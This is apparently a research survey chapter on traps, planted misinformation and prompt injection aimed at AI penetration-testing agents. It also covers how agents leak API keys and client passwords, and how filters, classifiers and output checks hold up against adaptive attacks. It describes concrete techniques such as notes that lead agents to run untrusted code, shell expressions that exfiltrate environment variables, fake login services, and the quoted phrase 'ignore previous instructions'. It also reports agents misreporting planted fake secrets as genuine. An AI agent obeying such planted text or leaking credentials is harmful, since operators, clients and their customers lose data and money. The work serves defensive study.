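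### False facts in place of instructions

A defender may not need to give the agent an instruction if planted text works best when it fits the agent's goal. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, USENIX Security Symposium, 2025) describes 15 techniques for defending a system against attacking agents. Only one requires prompt injection. Eleven rely wholly or partly on false information, and the others exploit quirks of language models.

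The "cloaks" hide weaknesses from the agent. For example, the target's owner might write in a log that an administrator has fixed every known flaw. Models often retain such a claim even when it appears somewhere odd, such as a web page's code. The "honey" techniques reveal that an agent is present. One is a link whose address labels it as a trap. Models will often follow it, though a skilled human would probably avoid it.

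The "traps" slow the agent down or stop it. One is a long list of invented vulnerabilities. Another puts a question about explosives in a login message, so that the model's safety training makes it refuse to continue. A third is a loop of three files, each of which refers the reader to the next for a password. GPT-4o recognised the loop but followed it again to double-check. PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, began to hallucinate hidden files after three rounds and hidden credentials after eight.

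In another experiment, PentestGPT consistently followed a chain of 250 nested folders to the bottom over 20 trials. The folders had enticing names but no hidden text telling the agent to continue. Mantis's tarpit may therefore have depended less on its repeated injections than its designers assumed.

For their main experiment, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues wrote 249 pieces of text and planted each one in 17 kinds of material that a tester might read, such as web pages, configuration files and filenames. They presented the resulting 4,233 items to three agents, PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal, each running on four models. The average success rate was 55% with GPT-4o, 62% with Llama 3.1 70B, 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 68% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

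The experiment generally counted planting false information as a success if another language model judged that the planted text had entered the agent's running summary of what it knew. Success by this measure doesn't mean the attack was stopped, since an agent can record a false version number and still break into the target another way. The paper's example of a false all-clear is stricter, because the agent also had to stop looking for flaws. The experiment also assumed that the agent would come across the altered item.

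The researchers argue that an agent in a defended network will meet many traps, so its chance of escaping all of them is small. If each trap works with probability $p$ and the encounters are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ traps works is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

They calculate that five randomly chosen traps would catch an agent running on Llama more than 95% of the time. But the encounters probably aren't independent, because a model that detects one trap is likely to detect similar ones, so the true figure could be much lower.

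They also ran complete attacks on 11 practice machines, using PentestGPT with GPT-4o. It attacked each machine three times without defences and three times with ten planted items, while two certified testers supervised. It never found a way into the defended machines. However, it also failed to break into four of the 11 when they were undefended, so only the other seven show that the defence made a difference. The test also favoured the defence because the planted items used the combinations of text and location that had worked best in the main experiment.

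Finally, the researchers added injection wording, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, to the same planted text. This helped a few techniques but generally lowered success, often because the model or the service running it detected the manipulation and refused. In a smaller test on GPT-4o, injection wording lowered the success of invented vulnerabilities from 83% to 58%, but raised the success of text designed to trigger a refusal from 33% to 71%. The increase makes sense because that technique succeeds when the model refuses.

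### A note that recommends a command

One of the 15 techniques is on the border between planted misinformation and prompt injection. The defender leaves a note in which one employee warns another that attackers can use a new vulnerability to get into the company's systems by running a certain command, and asks the colleague to deal with it right away. The command actually downloads and runs a program chosen by the defender. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used this technique to get all three agents to run untrusted code on the agents' own machines. It also worked when the note was written as a filename.

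GPT-4o fell for this technique and a related one in 75% of cases, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided the commands 44% of the time. The command may not have run in every successful case, because under the paper's general rule a case could count as successful once the planted text had entered the agent's notes.

The researchers classify the note as misinformation. It gives the agent no order, and its writer only asks a colleague to deal with the flaw, but it contains a ready-made command and the trap works only if the agent runs it. One way to classify such a text is to ask whether acting on it would still be harmful if its claims were true. A tester who learned that a certain command opened the company's systems would be right to try it, so the note's harm comes from its false claim, which makes it planted misinformation. An order to abandon the operator's task and run a command would be harmful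 even if it contained no false statement. Mantis's congratulatory text is a mixture, because it gives the agent an order and justifies it with a false claim.

Unlike most planted misinformation, the note contains a command, so a filter that searches for commands might catch it. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini and colleagues use no command. They plant a program that seems essential, and the agent decides for itself to download and then run it.

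### Tests on newer models

The results for Mantis and *Cloak, Honey, Trap* are dated, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are several generations old. Developers increasingly train models and build agents to resist injected text, as Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues note in *Say Shibboleth* (2026). Nobody seems to have rerun either set of experiments unchanged on current models.

Three studies from late 2026 compare how often agents compromise a real target with and without traps. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) tested eight agents, including Claude Code, PentestGPT, PentAGI and CAI, with two models each. Roh and colleagues tested ARTEX and an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, and Ghifiardi used small models that run on an ordinary computer.

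| Study | Attacker | Defence | Compromised without defence | Compromised with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Eight agents on Claude or DeepSeek models | Fixed false replies | 46 of 48 | 44 of 48 |
| Wang and colleagues | The same eight agents | False replies that adapt to the agent | 46 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Roh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | Lures and rerouting | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
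| Roh and colleagues | ARTEX on DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Lures and rerouting | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Roh and colleagues | ARTEX, new tasks | Lures and rerouting | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Ghifiardi | Qwen 3.5, 4 billion parameters | A fake key in place of a real leaked one | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In the study by Wang and colleagues, fixed traps barely helped. All four failed attacks were by PentestGPT, which had already failed once with no trap. Adaptive traps worked better, mainly against the agents CAI and pentestagent when both ran on DeepSeek models. With only three runs per setup, differences between individual agents could easily be due to chance. Still, agents reached the real target in 92% of runs despite the fixed traps, compared with less than 3% under Mantis. Newer models may partly explain the gap, but the two studies also used different decoys and targets.

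Roh and colleagues got much better results with a system that doesn't rely on the bait to keep the agent occupied. Before any attack, Claude Opus 4.8 reads the application's code and plans fake pages, hints and credentials. If a visitor uses one of these, or attacks a part of the application that the plan marks as risky, a router sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. In about half of the defended runs, ARTEX's exploit worked on the copy while the real system stayed intact.

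The researchers had told the attacking agents to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts. They had also designed the traps partly by watching Opus 4.8 attack the same 40 tasks, which makes the first of their three results look better than it should. They did not use the 20 new tasks to design the traps. Nine of ARTEX's 40 defended runs on the original tasks were invalid, so its zero there comes from 31 runs.

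A hired tester whose agent ended up on the copy could still find real flaws, because the copy has the same ones as the original. The planted secrets would be a bigger problem. ARTEX reported a fake secret as genuine on 30 of 120 defended tasks, and in 20 of those cases it had no working exploit. Five times it labelled one planted item a decoy and presented another as real. A client who received such a report would waste time investigating a leak that never happened.

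In Ghifiardi's experiment, the fake key prevented no more thefts than an ordinary repair. Removing the leaked key without setting a trap also reduced successful thefts to 0 of 20. The trap did expose the attacker, since the agent used the fake key and lost its access in 19 of 20 sessions. But an agent that finds a real weakness first has little reason to touch a decoy. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi left the real leak open and placed decoys beside it. The agent ignored them, took the real key and exported the records within six requests. Both models were tiny by current standards, but the result matches Mantis's failures, in which agents moved on to a real service before the trap could work.

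*AgentSnare* (2026) argues that fixed traps lose influence over a capable agent as it explores further. Its system instead uses a language model to invent a decoy machine during the attack and keeps the details consistent across replies. Roh and colleagues report that agents given three attempts at each of 15 tasks never exploited the real target.

Agents can also learn to recognise decoys. In *Rouxii* (2026), Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues report that an agent correctly identified open-source honeypots (decoy systems) 97% of the time when given a description of the telltale signs, compared with 19% without it. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026), Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues had attacking agents weigh their suspicions and skip machines that looked fake, which helped them use a limited budget on real ones. A criminal loses little by skipping a suspicious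 machine, but a hired tester who does so may leave a real part of the client's network untested.

Suspicion also slows people down. *Rouxii* cites an experiment with 130 professional testers in which a warning alone about possible deception led them to make less progress and spend more effort, even when they couldn't reliably tell which systems were decoys. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues saw a similar effect in agents they had hardened against their traps, and many of those agents also avoided harmless material.

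A trap can also gather information without tricking the agent into doing anything harmful. *Say Shibboleth* describes services that release a credential that looks valuable only after the visitor has, for example, written a record explaining a change. Models write such records in different styles. Using the text and any name the agent gave for itself, Pasquini and colleagues correctly identified the attacking model from 15 candidates about 90% of the time. In a separate test, they identified the surrounding agent software from four candidates with 92% accuracy. An owner who knows the model could choose an injection that works on it, as the designers of Mantis had proposed in 2024.

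### The dispute over hacking back

Mantis's counter-attack is a form of hacking back, in which the victim of an attack breaks into the attacker's computer. Doing so without permission is a crime in most countries, and being attacked does not by itself give permission. The Mantis paper acknowledges legal and ethical concerns, and its experiments ran only on isolated machines. Two years later, *Say Shibboleth* describes such designs as "not generally applicable" because they can count as hacking back. That judgement covers both Mantis's counter-attack and BlackSea, although Pasquini worked on all three projects.

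A counter-attack can also hit the wrong party. Attackers often work through computers they have already broken into, so the reverse shell may open on another victim's machine. It may also open on the machine of a hired tester who had permission to test the target and may store other clients' records.

The Mantis paper offers the tarpit as a more widely usable alternative. The tarpit runs on the owner's machine, so the owner never breaks into the attacker's. Rerouting an attacker to a copy of the application has the same legal advantage. The tarpit also works when the attacker has put the agent in a sandbox, which can make a counter-attack useless. But it is meant to cost the attacker money, and the paper suggests a variant that makes the agent waste computing power on cracking meaningless passwords. This leaves open whether an owner may deliberately cost someone else money.

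A defender who avoids prompt injection may still be hacking back. The false note about a vulnerability contains no instructions for the agent, but it can lead to the defender's program running on the attacker's machine. The defender might argue that the agent chose to run the program. The same argument could be made about the booby-trapped files in BlackSea, but *Say Shibboleth* treats those as a possible form of hacking back. The legal objection concerns what happens to the attacker's machine, however the defender words the bait.

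Misdirection can also harm legitimate users. Soosahabi and Namsani did not study its effects on them, and they accept that a clear refusal is sometimes the better response to a person. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a decoy as strong but inconclusive evidence, and responding with a limited, reversible measure such as a 15-minute block. A hired tester could resolve such a block by phoning the client, but a call could not undo a counter-attack that had already copied other clients' records.

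## How an agent gives away passwords and keys

An attacker can steal passwords and keys from a security agent without getting a shell on the operator's machine. The agent carries these credentials, and its normal work includes sending data to the target and logging in to services it finds.

### Whose secrets the agent holds

The operator's secrets include the model's API key and often keys for cloud services and commercial attack tools such as Cobalt Strike. A thief could use any of them in the operator's name and at the operator's expense.

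The client's secrets are the logins for the accounts it provides for the test. Without them, an agent can test only public pages, according to AWS's *Provide authentication credentials for penetration testing*, part of the guide to Amazon's testing agent. Many applications also ask for a one-time code, so the client can give the agent the secret that an authenticator app uses to generate those codes. XBOW's *Define authentication for testing* describes the same arrangement for a rival product. An attacker who steals that secret can keep generating valid codes, whereas a single stolen code usually expires within about a minute. Either leak harms the client and any customers whose records the account can open.

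The agent also collects credentials during the test, for example from configuration files and logs. These credentials often belong to the client's employees or suppliers, who may not know that a test is under way.

RedAmon, one of the 12 open-source agents that Pasquini and colleagues examined, runs its commands in a separate container from its controlling software. But its developers gave both containers the same internal key, which opens every user's saved conversations, including any passwords typed into the chat. A target that took over the command container could therefore read the test accounts of the operator's other clients. In 11 of the 12 agents, all except STRIX, the researchers could reach at least the model key once they controlled the part that runs commands.

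### An agent that sends its own settings

Programs often receive their keys through environment variables, which are named settings that the operating system passes to a program and to any other program it starts. A command that the agent runs can therefore usually read all of the agent's variables.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning used this to steal a key from CAI without opening a reverse shell. On their web page, they used the same pretext as before, a supposed vulnerability to exploit, but asked for the result of a short expression made up of a greeting and shell shorthand for the machine's environment variables. CAI put the expression in a form submission to the server, and the shell on CAI's side replaced the shorthand with the variables and their values before the request went out. The server received about three kilobytes of them, including an API key (a password that one program uses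 to identify itself to another) and the type of agent running.

An operator watching the session might not have noticed anything wrong, because testers often submit shell expressions through web forms to see whether the target runs them. If CAI was trying to do that, it mistakenly wrote the command so that the expression ran on its own side first. It may instead have obeyed the page, but the paper doesn't include the reasoning that would show which happened. The paper also doesn't give a separate success rate for the leak, although it lists this kind of expression under direct execution, the category that succeeded in all 20 attempts.

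The stolen settings also suggest that CAI was running inside a development container. The container did not protect the key because the key was also inside it. Limits on network traffic would not have helped much either, since the settings went to the target, which the agent must be able to reach.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning responded with a rule that blocks web requests containing such expressions. The rule would stop this demonstration, but it checks how a command is written rather than what data leaves the machine. Keeping the key out of the agent's environment would be more reliable. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning also warn that one hostile server could collect keys from many of CAI's thousands of users, because each user's agent would send its own key.

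### A login page mentioned in a public post

Many applications use single sign-on, which lets a user log in to several applications with one account. When a user logs in, the application redirects the browser to a separate service, called an identity provider, often on a different domain. The user enters a password there, and the provider sends the browser back with proof of identity. An agent that refused to leave the application's domain could not log in, so it could not test anything behind the login page.

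Markus Vervier (2026), who runs the security firm Persistent Security, showed how to exploit this in *Oh Hai AI! Pwning AI Pentesters*, a talk at the security conference TROOPERS. In his hypothetical example, a company has a public code repository and continuously runs an AI agent against a staging copy of its application, which developers use for testing before a release. An attacker posts a bug report in the repository about a problem with the application's built-in identity provider and includes an address the attacker owns. The agent reads the report while gathering information, decides the login service is worth testing, and tries to log in with the account the company gave it.

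Vervier built a fake identity provider, HON-AI, that imitates the login systems of Okta, Microsoft and others and records whatever the agent submits. It then returns a plausible error, such as an expired password or a request for a one-time code, so the agent will try something else. Another of his programs, UZI, posts references to the fake service across forums, support tickets and user profiles. Each reference contains a unique identifier, so the attacker can tell which target a stolen password came from.

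Vervier says this is not prompt injection, and he is right about the bug report. It is planted misinformation, because it makes a false claim without instructing the agent to do anything. Some of UZI's other templates, such as notices that the company has moved to a new login service, could be closer to instructions.

Unlike most of the attacks on CAI or those by Mantis, this one doesn't require control over what the target's server returns. The attacker also doesn't need to know whether or when a test will take place.

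There is little evidence that it works. The outline of the TROOPERS talk, *Counteroffensive AI* (2026), describes a live demonstration that captures a user's password, then a client secret (an application's password) and then a one-time code. Vervier set up the target application himself, and neither the outline nor the slides name the agent or its model. The slides give no success rates. According to the outline, the talk would also summarise what he told vendors, but the slides include no vendor's reply, and no vendor appears to have answered publicly.

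### Whether the obvious defences fail

Vervier rejects all four defences he considers. He concludes that the weakness is part of the design and that vendors can't remove it without removing a feature they sell. His objections are much stronger for an agent that knows nothing about its target than for one whose client has provided an account.

An allowlist would let the agent log in only at approved addresses. Vervier objects that this breaks custom and internal identity providers. The objection is a good one against a general list of well-known providers, but a client could write its own list before the test, since a client that can issue a test account should also know where that account logs in. In most tests where nobody can supply a list, the client supplies no password either.

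Some vendors already ask for such a list. AWS's *Create a penetration test* has the client enter outside login services, such as Okta and Auth0, as addresses the agent may visit but not attack. Vanta, through which customers can order XBOW's tests, offers a similar "Visit" setting. XBOW's *Scope configuration* says XBOW enforces the list at the network level and blocks any domain that isn't on it. The agent then couldn't reach a fake login service unless someone had approved its domain.

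XBOW's procedure leaves a way for that to happen. XBOW drafts the list itself from the domains its agent contacts during set-up, and marks outside domains as safe to visit until the client reviews them. If the agent came across Vervier's fake service at this stage, its address could end up in the draft. HON-AI generates addresses that contain the client's name, so a hurried reviewer might approve one. The reviewer also has a reason to approve doubtful domains, because a missing login domain can end the test early and waste what the client paid for it.

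A redirect check would let the agent enter a password only on a page the application itself had sent it to. Vervier objects that this fails for undocumented services, and finding forgotten login pages is part of a tester's job. But the agent can report such a page without entering the client's password, and someone can then find out who owns it. A more serious problem is that an intruder who controls the application can change where it redirects. The check therefore helps against a stranger's post but not against a compromised target. A list of approved addresses fixed before the test could also catch the changed address.

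Vervier also argues that better instructions can't help, because the model can't verify who owns a domain. The outline on the TROOPERS website makes an exception for someone who knows "in advance what the target will look like". This is a large exception, since a client can tell the agent which domain is genuine.

His last objection is that asking a person to confirm each login defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. But with a list in place, the agent would need to ask only before sending a client's password to an unlisted address, which should be rare in an ordinary test.

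### Measurements on other kinds of agent

No study seems to have measured how often penetration-testing agents give passwords to fake login services. The nearest evidence comes from general assistants. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 fictional services with genuine and deceptive login pages, and counts a leak only when an agent submits account information. When a user gave the agent a deceptive link and asked it to log in, leak rates ranged from 19.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 76.7% for Llama 3.1 8B.

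In another test, the agents sorted an inbox containing a deceptive message, and nobody asked them to log in. This is closer to Vervier's attack, because the agent comes across the address by itself. Excluding Llama, the six models leaked in 1.8% to 40.1% of cases. The lowest rates partly reflect inaction. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 1.8% of cases, but it submitted nothing in 88.3% of the genuine ones. A penetration-testing agent that logged in so rarely would be of little use on an application that requires a login.

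The study also tested whether instructions reduce leaks. When the user asked GPT-5-mini to be cautious, leaks fell by 50.5 percentage points, but completed genuine logins fell by 46.9. When the user instead gave it the official domain and told it to compare the site's address with that, its leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and it completed more of the genuine logins. Five of the seven models improved on both measures. So instructions can help when they include a fact to check, but a 22.4% leak rate is still far too high, especially as ordinary software can compare two addresses correctly every time.

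Some cases used the correct address over an unencrypted connection, which someone on the network could read, rather than a fake address. When asked to log in, Opus 4.8 leaked credentials in 90.6% of these cases but in only 9.4% of the cases with a misspelled domain. Its overall rate of 31.2% therefore overstates how often a misspelled domain fools it.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates in *LoginTrap*. They copied 80 real web pages and added a pop-up that made logging in seem necessary to continue. They gave the agents invented personal details and ordinary tasks, such as finding information on the page. Across four models, the agents clicked the login button in 93% of runs and entered sensitive information in 86%. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now old. The researchers had also used GPT-4o to write and screen the pop-up text. Existing defences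 reduced the leaks but did not eliminate them.

Penetration-testing agents could well do worse than the inbox assistants, since trying to log in to unfamiliar services is part of their job. Both studies also found that agents often continue after accepting the fake page. In *CredLeakBench*, they went on to fill in a follow-up page asking for identity and financial details. HON-AI's false errors also depend on agents continuing in this way.

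### Test accounts, rotation and hidden passwords

Vervier advises clients to create accounts used only for penetration tests, change the credentials after each test, and search their users' posts for planted login addresses. The search is worth doing on the client's own forum or repository, but it can't cover everything an agent might read elsewhere.

Vendors also recommend separate accounts for testing. AWS suggests giving them the access of a typical user, not an administrator, and Aikido's *Setting Up Test Users* describes an agent that can create disposable users itself. A separate account limits what a thief can reach, provided it doesn't have access to real customers' data. But a test account can be easier to break into than an employee's. XBOW advises clients to switch off one-time codes temporarily if its agent can't handle the type they use, and to switch off account lockouts where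 possible. It also uses up to four extra accounts to check whether one user can see another's data, so there are more passwords to leak.

Changing credentials after a test, known as rotation, limits how long a stolen password works. It does nothing during the test, and continuous testing, as in Vervier's example, has no natural end at which to rotate them. XBOW keeps credentials on file and reuses them in later tests, so the client has to remember to replace them. Rotation also has to replace the secret used to generate one-time codes and end any open sessions.

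Another approach is to keep credentials out of the model's context. The agent writes a request without the password, and a separate program, often called a broker or proxy, checks the destination, adds the password and sends the request on. Pasquini and colleagues recommend this for the keys an agent's tools need. They found that the part of an agent that runs commands can work without holding any secrets.

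This would defeat both attacks if the broker held every supplied credential. CAI's environment would have contained no key to send, and a broker with no entry for the fake identity provider would not have given it a password. But a hijacked agent could still misuse the broker. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a design in which an attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through the proxy but never sees the keys. The attacker could spend the operator's money on the model, up to the proxy's limits, until the operator shut the agent down.

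Storing a password in a vault does not by itself hide it from the agent. AWS lets clients keep credentials in an encrypted store, but the agent retrieves the password and follows written instructions on where to enter it. The client also assigns each password to an address, but AWS's guide doesn't say whether software prevents the agent from entering it elsewhere.

There is little experimental evidence for brokers. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype that handles web requests and SSH logins, and a plan for evaluating it against prompt injection. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a successful test in which an agent used an outside service without holding a reusable credential, and unrelated sites did not receive one either. The test covered one product in the researchers' own account. Logging in through a web page is harder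 to protect than calling a service with a key, because the site usually replies with a session token that works like a temporary password. The broker would have to keep that token from the agent too.

### What one leaked account exposes

Suppose a company that makes booking software for clinics commissions a test that runs from Monday to Friday. It gives the agent a support employee's single sign-on account and turns off one-time codes for it. The account gives access to 40,000 patient records, the employee's email and the company's support tickets. On Tuesday, the agent enters the password on a fake login page.

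| Precaution | What the attacker can open | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| None | Patient records, email and support tickets | Until someone changes the password, perhaps months later |
| Rotation after the test | Patient records, email and support tickets | Until Friday |
| Separate test account | A staging copy with invented patients | Until someone closes the account |
| Separate test account and rotation | A staging copy with invented patients | Until Friday |
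| Broker that knows the genuine login address | Nothing | Not applicable |

Rotation alone helps little here, because three days is enough time to copy the records. The separate account helps more than any other precaution a client can take without new software. An attacker who logs in with it can still see the application from inside, where they could look for the same flaws as the agent and then use them against the real system.

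None of this protects the credentials the agent finds during the test. A broker can't hide a password the agent has already read in one of the target's files. Because people reuse passwords, the agent also has good reason to try it in several places. The outline on the TROOPERS website describes an agent on a practice network that finds a password hint in a file and then tries the credentials everywhere. During the test, an allowlist would stop the agent from trying them on a stranger's server. Afterwards, the client has to change every password the agent found, so the operator's report needs to list each one and the addresses where the agent tried it.

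## Input filters, warnings and models trained to resist

An operator can try to stop hostile text at several points in the agent's loop. A pattern filter searches the target's reply for fixed strings, such as "ignore previous instructions", before the model reads it. A trained classifier works at the same point, but uses a machine-learning model that has learned from examples to tell hostile text from harmless text. A warning is a standing instruction from the developer not to obey anything the model reads on the target. An output check examines the model's reply or tool call before it takes effect. Before anyone runs the agent, the developer can also train the model to resist injection by exposing it to many attacks and rewarding it for finishing its task without obeying them.

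Warnings and training work only if the model behaves well. The other three defences are separate pieces of software, so an attacker has to get past them as well as persuade the model. But a filter can also block harmless text, and the share of harmless inputs it blocks is its false positive rate. This rate matters more for a penetration-testing agent than for an office assistant, because the shell commands and encoded strings that a filter might block are often the evidence the agent needs.

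### CAI's guardrails

After hijacking CAI, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning built four layers of defence for it. The first is a container, and the other three filter text. One makes CAI's tool return an error instead of a web page if the reply contains both a certain phrase about following a directive and the characters that begin an embedded shell command. Another refuses to save scripts that would decode a base64 command and run it. The last uses pattern matching and a language model to detect subtler injection attempts, and blocks outgoing web requests that contain shell expressions. An operator can switch the guardrails off with one setting.

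With the guardrails on, none of 140 attacks succeeded, compared with 128 of 140 without them. However, the test used the same 14 attacks that the guardrails were built to stop, each repeated ten times. The phrase about a directive comes from the researchers' own hostile pages. An attacker who worded the note differently would avoid that rule, though another layer might still catch the attack.

Even for exact repeats of the same attacks, 140 failures don't prove a success rate of zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of 140 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{140}$. The largest $p$ that would still produce this result 5% of the time is

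$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/140} \approx 0.021,$$

so the data are compatible with a success rate of up to about 2%. The attempts were probably not independent either, because a pattern rule that blocks a page once will block it every time. If only the 14 different attacks count, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 19%. That limit would apply to a new attack picked at random from the same pool, and a real attacker would pick one that the rules miss.

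The paper also claims that the guardrails wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of harmless inputs, but it reports no test of this. To support the claim at the same level of confidence, the researchers would have needed to test about 3,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms. They measured an average delay of 12.3 milliseconds. A call to a large language model normally takes much longer, so the pattern rules probably made most of the decisions. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning describe the protection as fragile and expect new model abilities to create ways around it.

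### Hardened agents in "Cloak, Honey, Trap"

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues measured false alarms when they tested whether an attacker could harden an agent against their traps. They tried eight kinds of protection on PentestGPT running on GPT-4o. The training data consisted of 2,000 items of the kind a tester reads, half clean and half containing a trap.

| Protection | Traps that still worked | Clean inputs wrongly flagged |
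|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | Not applicable |
| Excerpts from the paper added to the context | 78.1% | 8.8% |
| Similar known traps added to the context | 74.0% | 8.1% |
| Simple classifier based on word frequencies | 70.4% | 5.8% |
| Majority vote of several protections | 14.2% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o retrained on the examples | 10.7% | 49.2% |
| Larger trained classifier (DeBERTa) | 5.0% | 66.1% |
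| Standing instructions describing the traps | 1.0% | 94.1% |
| Defensive text optimised by computer | 0.35% | 99.0% |

The protections that stopped most traps did so mainly by rejecting most inputs, including clean ones. The optimised text made the agent flag 99.65% of traps and 99.02% of clean inputs, so a flag did almost nothing to distinguish them. The larger classifier cut trap success from 84% to 5%, but it also discarded two-thirds of the genuine clues, so an agent using it will find little.

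The majority vote, which the researchers call an ensemble, seems the best compromise. But a defended network contains many traps, and 14.19% per trap adds up. Over ten independent traps, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1419)^{10} \approx 0.78.$$

The true figure is probably lower, since real traps are not independent. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, though the paper doesn't do that calculation. If an exploit depends on four genuine clues and the ensemble has a 25% chance of wrongly rejecting each one, it accepts all four only about 32% of the time.

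False alarms also outnumber real ones when traps are rare. If an agent reads 1,000 items on a target and ten contain traps, the ensemble would flag about eight of the traps and 248 clean items. A person reviewing the flags would find about one real trap in every 31.

GPT-4o produced the test items by rewording the training items, which made the test easier for the protections. But a current model might separate traps from clues better than GPT-4o, so the results may understate how well the protections would work now. Most of the traps were also planted misinformation, which contains no instruction for a filter to detect.

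### Attackers who adapt

Both of these tests used attacks chosen before the defence was in place, whereas an adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack until it works. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two studies of adaptive attacks. In one, the attacks beat all eight published defences against indirect injection, with success rates above 50%. In the other, they had success rates above 90% against 12 defences, including some designed to stop users from breaking a model's safety rules.

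The second study, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), tested 12 defences. One of them, spotlighting, uses special markers to separate trusted text from other text, like the "treat as data" markers that failed to protect CAI. Another repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model following it. An automated attacker got past both defences more than 95% of the time. Human attackers also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on the repeated request.

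A defence's results against fixed attacks may not predict how well it resists adaptive ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack on each of several defences for a small model. The average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks failed up to half the time against adaptive ones. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a filter that cleans up incoming text, which mostly worked until an attacking model had ten rounds to reword its attack.

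*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight defences on tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents. Its adaptive attack rewrites the injected text in ten styles, such as an author's note or a system update. If none works, the attack makes the text subtler if the defence detected it, or more forceful if the model ignored it.

| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Score on clean tasks |
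|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 72% | 99% | 0.74 |
| PISanitizer | Removes suspect text | 4% | 86% | 0.74 |
| PromptArmor | Removes suspect text | 58% | 92% | 0.74 |
| DataFilter | Removes suspect text | 22% | 58% | 0.63 |
| PromptGuard | Blocks suspect inputs | 25% | 92% | 0.66 |
| PIGuard | Blocks suspect inputs | 22% | 79% | 0.72 |
| DataSentinel | Blocks suspect inputs | 12% | 45% | 0.55 |
| Attention Tracker | Blocks suspect inputs | 0% | 1% | 0.15 |
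| SecAlign++ | Trains the model to resist | 7% | 21% | 0.58 |

PISanitizer would have looked nearly perfect without the last attack, which makes it the clearest example of how fixed tests can mislead. Attention Tracker stopped almost every attack but also blocked most of the legitimate work, much like the hardened versions of PentestGPT. The model trained to resist injection did better than any filter that left the system usable. The attacker was Qwen3-4B, a small model that runs on an ordinary computer, so these success rates don't show what a stronger attacker could do.

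Geng and colleagues also tested planted misinformation by adding false statements, but no instructions, to documents and asking the model questions about them. The model gave the false answer 81% of the time with no defence, 81% with PIGuard, 67% with PISanitizer, 58% with SecAlign++ and 44% with DataSentinel. Attention Tracker reduced the rate to 1%, but with it the model answered none of the clean questions.

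### The study in which only output checks held

In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues reported in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* that one kind of defence survived an adaptive attacker. They put three secrets, including an authentication token and a database access ID, in the standing instructions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacking agent then sent the chatbot ten messages per round, keeping and rewriting the most successful ones.

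No single defence failed completely within 25 rounds, but longer tests broke five of them. A pattern filter combined with a classifier on the input lasted 39 rounds, and written security rules lasted 49. Markers around the user's text lasted 84 rounds, and labels giving the developer's instructions priority lasted 247. Security rules placed both before and after the rest of the prompt lasted 277. A vendor who stopped testing after 25 rounds would have greatly overestimated all five.

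The surviving defence was ordinary application code that blocked any reply containing strings from the standing instructions. Deep and colleagues tested it alone and in combination with the other defences, running each setup three times for 500 rounds, and recorded no leaks. They report 15,000 attacks in total, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.

The result of zero leaks shows that the filter's code worked, but not that the secrets were safe, because the scoring program detected leaks by searching for the same strings as the filter. If the chatbot had spelled a secret backwards, the filter would have let it through and the scorer would have recorded no leak. The researchers acknowledge that encoded or reworded secrets could get past both.

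Deep and colleagues also removed the output check from the combined defence. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 then leaked something, and the highest severity score was 0.10. A complete secret scores at least 0.30, so by the study's measure no complete secret leaked. This weakens the conclusion that defences relying on the model always fail, because several imperfect ones together protected the secrets throughout the test. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends its product.

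In this experiment, the attacker was the user, the chatbot had no tools, and the only harm was that certain known strings might appear in a reply. A hijacked penetration-testing agent, by contrast, does harm through its tool calls, and nobody can list all the harmful commands in advance.

The method fits the operator's own keys better, because the operator knows exactly what they are. But when CAI leaked its settings, the shell filled in the key only after the model had written the command, so a check on the model's output would have found nothing. The operator would have to check the request as it left the machine, before encryption, and an attacker could still evade that check by asking for the key in encoded form.

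### INFUSE

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that are more like penetration testers. Each agent could run one shell command per turn in a container to complete tasks such as fixing a program or setting up a server. The researchers hid instructions in files, filenames, settings, archives and command output. Their 56 attacks included stealing login keys, creating administrator accounts and installing backdoors.

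Across 19 models and 26,220 attacks without defences, the average success rate was 19.6%, with rates for individual models ranging from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Sonnet's figure is misleading because a spending limit cut off many of its runs. The overall average may also be too low, because GPT-4o-mini judged whether each attack had succeeded and tended to miss some successes when compared with human reviewers.

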